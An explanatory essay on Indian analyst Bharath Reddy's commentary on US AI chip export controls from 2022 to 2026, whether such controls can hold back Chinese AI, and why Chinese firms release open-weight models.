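# Bharath Reddy on US–China technology competition and export controls

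## Who Bharath Reddy is and how US chip controls developed

Bharath Reddy is an Indian policy analyst who writes about artificial intelligence, semiconductors and the rivalry between the United States and China. He is an Associate Fellow with the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. Before working in policy, he spent 12 years building software for 4G LTE base stations, the radio sites that connect mobile phones to a network. The Takshashila Institution's profile page *Bharath Reddy* lists his fields as AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications, and his recent subjects include the AI supply chain, generative AI and copyright, and the spread of AI use through India's economy. He writes for the Indian newspapers The Hindu, Indian Express and Deccan Herald and for the Economic & Political Weekly. He has also written for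 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Strategist and the Center for the Advanced Study of India at the University of Pennsylvania. He manages Takshashila's graduate certificate in technology policy, which he once took himself, according to the institution's older page *Bharath Reddy*.

Reddy often writes with others, including Rijesh Panicker, Nitin Pai and Saurabh Todi, so many of the positions in his work are joint. The commentary discussed here dates from 2025 and 2026, and it covers the US chip controls of 2022 to 2024 after some of their results had become visible.

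### Why a government can control AI chips

An AI model needs a vast amount of calculation, or compute, first for training and then for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this well because they perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, invented the GPU in 1999 for computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what photographs show, and the company then shifted its investment towards AI, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports.

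Few companies can make such chips or the machines that produce them. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher list the leading firms at each stage in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom, all American, sell the advanced processors. Designers lay out the circuits with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA. Chip factories, such as those of Taiwan's TSMC, print the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and process the silicon with tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. KLA supplies the inspection equipment, and Cymer, a specialist firm, supplies the light source inside a lithography machine. Memory supply is even more concentrated. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks layers of memory close to the processor so that data arrives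 fast enough to keep it busy. In 2023, three companies held the whole market for it: SK Hynix with 53 percent, Samsung with 38 and Micron with 9.

Any of these stages can be a chokepoint, where so few firms or states control the supply that they can cut others off. Nearly all of the firms are in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Chips are also physical goods that have to be shipped, unlike algorithms. The Takshashila Institution's analysts start from the same premise in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, published in May 2025. The amount of compute a developer uses roughly indicates what the resulting model can do, so control over chips gives some control over who can build advanced models. The analysts have doubts about how long that control will last.

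### "Small yard, high fence"

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies that act as force multipliers, including AI. The approach was called "small yard, high fence". Washington would place strict controls on only a small set of goods, the most advanced chips and the means of making them, and American companies could go on selling China less advanced chips and equipment.

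According to CSIS, the plan's designers wanted to degrade China's AI capabilities over time more than to hamper its progress at once, for both military and economic reasons. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees all the rules since then as part of a long trend of limiting the compute Chinese companies have to develop frontier AI for military and civilian use.

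### The controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule blocked sales to China of the chips themselves, the design software and manufacturing machines that China would need to produce its own, and the components for building such machines.

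BIS used two measures to decide which chips counted as advanced. The first was total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800. The second was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so BIS expected slow connections to be a serious handicap. But the ban covered only chips that crossed both thresholds. Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 and H100 chips high, slowed their connections, and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. Chinese developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

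BIS closed that route in October 2023 with a follow-up to its first rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The new rule dropped the interconnect test, and its controls could apply to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. It also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip, to cover small chips that calculate as efficiently as large ones. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told chip designers that if they engineered another product to fall below the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

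The other gap was geographic. The 2022 rule mainly covered buyers inside China, so a Chinese firm could still buy through a subsidiary or partner abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. BIS restated that requirement two and a half years later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), apparently because not everyone had understood it.

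The third round came in December 2024, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It turned to memory and to machines:

- BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the generation known as HBM2E upwards. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung for it.
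- It claimed authority over chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Until then a company could make the same machine in an overseas factory and legally sell it to an advanced Chinese chip plant, provided no American took part.
- It put 140 more companies on the Entity List, the US blacklist of firms that sellers may supply only with a licence. Several belonged to the opaque network of suppliers around Huawei.

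One of the smaller changes shows how narrow the gaps in the rules had become. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had connected an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, so the two effectively worked as a single plant. American rules restricted sales to the advanced factory but allowed them to the older one. BIS now made sellers check whether a customer's site had such a connection to an advanced one.

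### The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Earlier controls applied to China, a few other adversaries and the countries through which goods might reach them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers by how much Washington trusted them. The United States and 18 close allies, such as the United Kingdom and Japan, had unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo had no access. All other countries, including India, were in the middle tier and had controlled access. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Reddy uses "AI diffusion" differently from the rule's title, to mean the adoption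 of AI across an economy.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date BIS, by then under the Trump administration, withdrew it, saying it would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had also objected, arguing that the rule was presented as "anti-China" but would hurt American competitiveness without improving security.

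BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that lawyers spent the eighteen months after the announcement unsure which parts still applied. People usually call the announcement a repeal, as the Takshashila Institution does, but it was legally weaker than one.

Takshashila's analysts welcomed the withdrawal and thought that the controls had long since stopped covering only a "small yard" of technologies. They cited Pranay Kotasthane, who has written with Reddy. Kotasthane had tested the diffusion rule against the principle, named after the economist Jan Tinbergen, that a government needs a separate policy instrument for each target. The rule was a single instrument meant to preserve the American lead, manage security risks, leave American firms free to sell around the world and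 serve foreign policy. This criticism of the diffusion rule is fair, but it applies less well to the October 2022 controls, which had a narrower purpose.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance alongside the withdrawal, and together they made the controls on China stricter:

- It warned companies everywhere, including those outside the United States, against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS held that the way these chips were made had violated US export law, so that anyone using them without permission risked criminal penalties.
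- It told suppliers not to provide advanced chips to cloud companies and data centres that they suspected of training AI models for Chinese firms.
- It published warning signs of diversion, the practice of routing chips to China through intermediaries. Examples were a customer who had never bought such chips before 2022, a sudden jump in orders, and a company with hardly any presence online.

The analysts at Takshashila expected the Huawei warning to be extremely hard to enforce because monitoring who uses which chip would take so many staff.

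In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In November it suspended this rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### The H200 opening and the turn to remote access

The next major change loosened the controls. President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, and in December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one step below its Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in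 China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, which meant that it would normally refuse them. Now it would judge them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to customers in the United States, American orders took priority, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. Routing the chips through the United States also let Washington collect its 25 percent. Sellers had to name remote users in China and other embargoed countries. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' sites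 outside China.

By this stage the purpose of the controls had become hard to state. BIS still spoke of maintaining American technological superiority, but selling China the second-best chip is not an obvious way to keep the largest possible lead. Tang and Tran find it unresolved whether Washington wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it grows.

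Chinese firms could also rent American chips. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese customer train a model on Nvidia chips that nobody could legally ship to Shanghai, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The May 2025 guidance narrowed this gap slightly. A new rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026 and put into effect three days later, largely closes it for big customers. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Fewer than 600 chips at January's ceiling of 21,000 TPP would reach that figure. Data centres that already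 serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American parent companies. BIS chose these five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). India is not among them. The rule also formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

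Politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was being criticized over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the bureau's own rule. The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that he often takes punitive steps on technology before such meetings.

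The H200 trade then stopped, although Washington had not withdrawn its permission. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its latest quarter, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of Nvidia's older chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

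Congress may still go further than the administration. The House has passed a bill that would write control over remote access into law, and senators are considering others that would let Congress review chip licences or have the Commerce Department track chips after sale. On 30 November, Nvidia, with Huang back as chief executive, tried to pre-empt Congress by promising to make the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. BIS is taking public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

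## Whether chip controls can hold back Chinese AI

Reddy argues against relying on chip controls in a May 2025 Takshashila Institution paper on the end of the diffusion rule, written with Rijesh Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad. They claim that controls on chips alone will not be an effective way to restrict progress in AI, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In their conclusion they make a stronger claim, which they do not always keep separate from the first, that attempts to control the spread of AI through hardware and software "are likely to fail". Whether that is right depends on what counts as failure, since a control that does not stop a rival may still slow it down.

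### Restricted chips still reach Chinese firms

The authors accept the premise behind the controls and add that the compute used for large models has doubled roughly every ten months since 2015. At that rate, the requirement grows about twelvefold in three years, so a developer limited to its old chips would soon fall behind.

But Chinese firms kept getting new chips. Malaysia's imports of computing systems and parts, including AI chips, soared while the restrictions were in force, and Chinese companies were reportedly the main clients of the data centres there. A select committee of the US Congress accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of training its models on restricted Nvidia chips. The Takshashila Institution authors expected stricter enforcement to bring more industrial espionage, hacking and shady deals, because scarcity makes the chips that get through more valuable.

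The Malaysian boom is weaker evidence of circumvention than the paper suggests, because renting computing power abroad was legal. The boom exposed a gap in the rules, which BIS largely closed in November 2026. Smuggling is harder to stop, as the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest. Even so, controls that let some chips through can leave a rival short of chips and make it pay more for those it gets. The paper does not estimate how many chips got through, though its argument depends on that number.

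### DeepSeek R1 as evidence

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The Takshashila Institution authors take it as proof that Chinese companies can keep advancing under the controls. DeepSeek trained R1 on a fraction of the compute that OpenAI used for its leading models, and the authors think the shortage of compute pushed Chinese engineers towards better algorithms and model designs. One such design is the mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text, so each answer takes less calculation. The authors also caution that AI development still needs more compute.

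However, R1 is better evidence of the loophole in the 2022 rule than of the effect of the stricter rules that followed. Chinese developers could legally buy Nvidia's H800 until October 2023, fifteen months before R1's release. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and the historian Chris Miller, likewise points to regulatory oversights that let China narrow the gap. American laboratories can also copy efficient methods and run them on many more chips.

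If DeepSeek did train on restricted chips, its success shows that the controls could be evaded, but much less about whether a developer can manage without the chips. The select committee also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger American one. That would make R1 cheaper to build than the American model, and partly dependent on it. Reddy and his co-authors report both accusations, yet they treat R1 mainly as a triumph of ingenuity under constraint, which it may partly have been.

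### From training to inference

The authors wrote in May 2025 that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were impressive but not a drastic advance on earlier ones, and that developers were turning to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in the world. They argued that inference would therefore matter more than training, and that inference does not need such advanced chips.

Progress in 2026 has made the remark about step changes outdated. Anthropic's Mythos model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and governments responded by considering checks on models before release. In a blog post discussed below, Reddy now cites Mythos as the sort of event that could shift AI policy. Kotasthane agrees that Mythos exposed a weakness in the world's software, but doubts that it changes the balance of national power. He expects other companies to catch up soon, and points to a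 launch by the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360.

The claim about inference is partly right, because answering one user takes far fewer chips than training a model, so slow connections between chips do less harm. But a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of an answer, so memory speed often determines how fast the answer comes. Washington also restricts memory speed, through its ban on high-bandwidth memory and the bandwidth limit in its January 2026 rule. Agents also work for long stretches, and a company with millions of users has to run many of them at once. The shift to inference therefore makes the quality of each chip less important and the total number of chips more important, which weakens controls on quality but leaves controls on quantity as useful as before.

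### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Researchers at the Takshashila Institution put Chinese chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion calculations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so matching one Blackwell on paper would take six to eight Huawei chips. If those figures are for 16-bit numbers, as seems likely, the Huawei chip scores at most 6,400 on BIS's measure of total processing performance. That is less than a third of the ceiling under which Nvidia has been able to seek export licences for China since January 2026.

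The authors expected China to narrow this gap because the controls gave it a reason to. They mention China's support for RISC-V, a free instruction set (the basic list of commands a processor can carry out), which means chip designers don't have to license one from Intel or Arm. Hass (2026) also writes, in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, that Chinese policymakers have reason to push even harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China is already developing everything from chips to applications.

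*Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a brief Kotasthane (2026) wrote without Reddy, shows more clearly how far the controls have slowed China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it remains stuck at 7-nanometre chips, while TSMC has moved on to 3 nanometres and beyond. Kotasthane thinks the controls may have given the United States two or three years at the leading edge. Lack of money is not holding China back. Huawei spent a record 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than a fifth of its revenue.

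Reddy concludes that restricting the best lithography machines may still make limited sense, but restricting chips does not. The May 2025 paper would have been stronger if it had made this distinction. Every chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is a possible order for Huawei, whereas a lack of lithography machines delays Huawei's own suppliers.

The export controls probably sped up China's drive to replace American chips by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior domestic ones, but they did not start it. Beijing had already set targets for making its own chips in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first American rule. Lifting the controls might not end the drive either. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying it, citing fears of hidden backdoors.

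Goswami (2026), a colleague of Reddy's at Takshashila, offers a more general test in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*. He studied past attempts to deny countries nuclear, space and computing technology, and found that denial works only when the supplying countries act together, the target cannot easily adapt or build its own version, and it has no other partners. The chip controls do fairly well on the first condition, since American allies have adopted similar rules, but they do well on the second only for the machines that are hardest to build. Goswami expects the rivalry to end in a lasting split of the world market into separate groups, which would hurt even countries that neither side is targeting.

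### Ideas, code and the value of delay

The last premise is that nobody can contain ideas. The Takshashila Institution authors think DeepSeek showed that whoever best combines hardware with algorithms and software will win, so a government that wants to contain AI would have to contain ideas and code as well. They compare this with nuclear weapons, where governments could control how fast knowledge spread, but it eventually became available to everyone.

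The comparison with nuclear weapons also seems to support the case for chip controls. Knowing how a bomb works was never enough to build one, so governments concentrated on controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to those materials. Supporters of the controls may also want only to slow China down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to three ideas that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who believes all three will give up a lot for a delay of two or three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons similarly when he compares selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

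For someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits come from decades of use across an economy, the same delay is worth little and loses American companies their customers. Kotasthane argues this openly, and the 2025 paper leans the same way, stressing that AI grew out of civilian uses and developed in the open. Its outdated remark about step changes matters here, because a three-year delay is only a nuisance when models are improving slowly. At the 2026 pace, three years cover several generations of models, so the case for delay is stronger than the authors allowed.

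### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

The United States has far more AI chips than China but does not seem to have far better models, which suggests that chips alone do not decide who leads in AI. The committee that investigated DeepSeek put China only about three months behind the United States. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 and its partners (the "G7+") at each layer of the industry. They rate the G7+ dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, China ahead in energy, and the two sides at parity in AI models.

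Chinese companies still need American chips. They spent more than $2 billion on Nvidia's Hopper chips in a single quarter of 2026, although Nvidia had already replaced that generation. These sales also make the controls hard to judge, because the industry that produced the Chinese models of 2026 had American chips that were bought legally, rented and probably smuggled. Nobody has observed how that industry would do under a ban that cut off all three sources.

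Kotasthane says the gap is narrow because AI capability comes from energy, chips, software, models and applications together, so a country short of one can lean on the others. China has plenty of electricity to run large numbers of less efficient chips, and about half the world's AI researchers. He says the controls assumed that denying China chips would deny it compute, which would in turn deny it AI capability, and that the last step no longer holds.

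"Broken" is probably too strong. Reddy accepts that some Chinese companies are likely short of compute, and a shortage can do damage that comparisons of the best models miss. A company with few chips can still train one excellent model, but it will struggle to run many experiments at once or to serve agents to hundreds of millions of people. Distillation also lets a follower stay close behind the leader without being able to overtake. The narrow gap is strong evidence that the controls have not kept Chinese models from the frontier, but poor evidence that compute no longer matters, which Reddy and his co-authors never claimed.

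### One instrument for several goals

Kotasthane's objection from Tinbergen's rule does not depend on how good Chinese models are. Chip export policy is a single tool, and Washington has two conflicting aims for it. Limiting the compute available to Chinese AI requires selling as little as possible, but keeping American chipmakers rich enough to stay ahead requires selling a lot, since sales in China pay for research. Kotasthane's 2026 brief draws these as competing loops, in which more exports increase the American industry's revenue and research, and fewer exports push China to find substitutes.

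The unclear purpose of the H200 arrangement illustrates the difficulty. But Tinbergen's rule is an argument for adding instruments, such as research subsidies or better security at AI laboratories, not for abandoning chip controls. The rule also allows a government to knowingly sacrifice a lesser goal. American officials could, for example, accept lower sales for Nvidia in exchange for a larger lead over China.

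### Trackers and limits inside the chip

Chip diversion has led some American lawmakers to look for a technical fix. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have built-in location tracking, and would require manufacturers and exporters to report diversion or tampering to the US government. The Takshashila Institution authors call the bill problematic. They say it would make chips more complex and expensive, raise fears of surveillance, and offend friendly countries that want to run their own technology without American monitoring. They like hardware-enabled governance even less, because the chip itself would limit what its owner can do. They say this would restrict harmless uses along with risky ones, while determined offenders looked for a way around it.

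Supporters can answer that a location check can be simple. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 20 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 2,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would rule out Shanghai. The server learns nothing about what the chip is calculating. The paper gives no figure for the cost. Nvidia's November 2026 promise of user checks at smaller cloud companies suggests that the industry can accept some monitoring, though those checks don't involve changing the chip.

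A better reply on autonomy is that without a way to find diverted chips, the US government falls back on cruder measures, such as the licences it now requires for AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries. An honest buyer in Malaysia may well prefer a location check to waiting for a licence.

Still, Reddy and his co-authors have a point about trust. A country that accepts a tracker has to believe that it will only ever report a location, and a later American government could make it do more. Beijing's warning about backdoors in the H20 shows that suspicion alone can cost Nvidia sales. The objection is strongest against limits on use, which would give a foreign government a say in what a data centre does.

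### Open standards and voluntary disclosure

The Takshashila Institution authors want "a multilateral consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure" instead of controls. They do not say what developers would disclose, to whom, or what would happen to one that lied. Baid and Reddy make a related argument in *Trump's AI Strategy*, an article for the Indian news site Moneycontrol. They say the US plan to dominate AI risks concentrating the market and weakening regulation worldwide, whereas open models and interoperable standards could spread the benefits more fairly. This is reasonable as a policy for access, but it does not answer an American official who worries about what the Chinese military will do with a better model.

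Reddy's later writing makes the proposal look even harder. The Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists an article he published in the Indian Express on 25 September 2026, in which he thought it unlikely that either country would hold back work on more powerful AI. Two months earlier, Reddy (2026) described the obstacles in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, borrowing the term "creative insecurity" from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. The term means that an outside military or economic threat leads rival domestic groups to unite behind heavy spending on technology.

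In Reddy's account, this insecurity drives two loops. In the first, a state that feels threatened subsidises its AI industry, the industry becomes more capable, and the other side feels threatened and does the same. In the second, both sides refuse binding commitments, so international agreements grow weaker, nobody trusts them, and the insecurity remains. Public pressure for regulation ought to slow the race, but it comes late because harms take time to show, and companies lobby against it with the money the race brings in.

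Reddy sees the second loop in the series of international AI summits from Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and Delhi, where declarations became broader and commitments weaker. He adds that the two most capable states walked away in Paris. If he means the United States and China, he is wrong, because China signed the Paris declaration and the United States and Britain refused. Signing a vague text committed Beijing to little, but the episode fits American reluctance better than a joint refusal by the two rivals.

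If Reddy is right about these loops, voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work. It is the weakest kind of commitment, and by his own reasoning a regime that nobody trusts gives no one a reason to slow down. The controls may also have helped put out of reach the consensus that Reddy wanted in their place. The Wire China reports that American experts blame the controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance, and that Washington's blacklisting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence added to the difficulty.

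Others are more hopeful. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals together, and recommends a light compact with common definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards. By mid-September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But that same month Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports. His warning assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal, but Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI at all. If that is correct, some of the insecurity comes from misreading China's aims.

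Reddy says the loops could be reversed by a shock that makes the danger obvious, as Mythos did, or by a better capacity to monitor AI, which would let governments react faster. Open standards could then survive as a common way of describing and testing risks. Disclosures would have to be ones that a rival can check. Checking any limit on training large models would probably require knowing where the big clusters of chips are, and the location tracking that Reddy and his co-authors rejected in 2025 is one of the few ways to find out.

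## How China has responded: open models and its own export rules

American controls have kept many of Nvidia's chips out of China, and Beijing has at times blocked others. In *The Logic of US-China AI Competition*, a January 2026 post for the Takshashila Institution, Reddy wrote that China had banned its companies from using Nvidia's AI chips, then softened its stance around the time Washington moved to allow sales of the H200. Nvidia sold Hopper chips to China later that year, which fits his account. Keeping Nvidia out protects Huawei's orders, but Chinese model developers need chips now.

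Chinese developers have been giving away their best models as open weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to theirs. The Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the share across the whole market is probably lower. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) offer five explanations for the practice and forecast when Beijing will start to restrict it.

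### Five explanations for the free models

The simplest explanation is that the models cost little to make. The authors' main evidence is DeepSeek's statement, in a peer-reviewed Nature article, that it trained R1 for $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. They compare this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American laboratories reportedly spend.

That comparison is wrong because the $294,000 covers only the work of turning an existing DeepSeek model, V3, into R1. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour per chip, that pays for 512 chips for twelve days. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. The authors themselves estimate that a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million to train in 2026, nearly 700 times the R1 figure, and they do not reconcile the two numbers.

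Other evidence besides the R1 figure supports the claim that Chinese models are cheaper. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and are six to nine months behind them. They save money by using efficient designs, by building on one another's published models, and through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3, and K3 has identified itself as Anthropic's Claude when asked what it is. Some of the efficiency may also have come from Nvidia. Reddy's January post reports a congressional committee's finding that the company gave DeepSeek extensive technical help. Low costs explain how a laboratory can afford to give a model away, but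 they don't explain its motive for doing so.

Prestige is one possible reason for China's open releases. R1's release wiped roughly $1 trillion off American technology shares and showed other countries that they had an alternative to American suppliers. They have some reason to want one, since Kumar and Sahu, in *Where Are They Now*, describe a US directive that suspended foreigners' access to the most advanced American model overnight. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time, announced a 29-country body called the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that contributing to open source "earns us respect". But Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, so prestige better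 explains why Beijing let the releases continue than why the companies began them.

Free models also undercut American laboratories, which need revenue from paying users to fund their next models. A free model doesn't have to be better than a paid one, only good enough for most customers. There is less evidence that Chinese companies intend this harm. Lee says they "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share", which sounds more like companies making the best of being behind. In 2024, before Moonshot published weights, its founder Yang Zhilin said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, and that laggards might do so "to stir things up". After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, Yang said it had published the weights partly out of conviction and partly as a market tactic, and that open weights helped to find customers who would build specialised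 products on the model.

The authors' fourth explanation is that China can absorb the cost. The state has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and provincial governments pay 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model. Capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which can then lend cheaply to favoured industries. This has led to overinvestment, as it did in solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. The cloud subsidies are the evidence most directly relevant to AI models. Overcapacity also explains low prices better than it explains free models, since solar manufacturers cut their prices but still sell their panels.

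Finally, free models can create demand for things China sells, including cloud computing, energy equipment and hardware. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, says this openly. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells the computing power to run them, and its cloud revenue grew 34 percent year on year in the quarter to September 2025. Of the five explanations, this is the most convincing for Alibaba, but it does not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no large cloud business. Customers can also run Qwen on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers without paying Alibaba.

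Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that the strategy is "overdetermined", meaning it has more reasons behind it than it needs, and should therefore last. They acknowledge that some of the reasons conflict, since models cannot be both cheap enough to need no subsidy and too expensive to build without one. A bigger difficulty is that companies and the party-state have different reasons. Companies want to win customers and sell cloud services, while the party-state cares about prestige and security. Beijing could therefore stop the releases even if all the companies' reasons still held.

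### Whether a shortage of chips explains the free models

Amit Kumar gave a different explanation in "Behind China's AI Gift, a Constraint", published in The Hindu on 30 July 2026. He separates the compute needed for training, which a laboratory can stockpile, from the compute needed for inference, which grows with every new user. A company can gather enough chips to train one model through domestic production, old stocks or the grey market. Serving a mass market can take ten to a hundred times as many, and the largest American companies have close to a million chips or more for this. A Chinese laboratory that cannot get enough chips to serve users itself publishes its weights and lets others run the model.

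Kotasthane and colleagues accept the distinction but reject the conclusion. They say Chinese cloud providers have too much inference capacity, and that older chips such as Nvidia's A100 or Huawei's Ascend 910B can handle inference. They also point out that Alibaba, which has more AI chips than any other Chinese company, publishes the most models, while start-ups with few chips have often tried to keep theirs closed. Meta, which was not hindered by export controls, also published weights.

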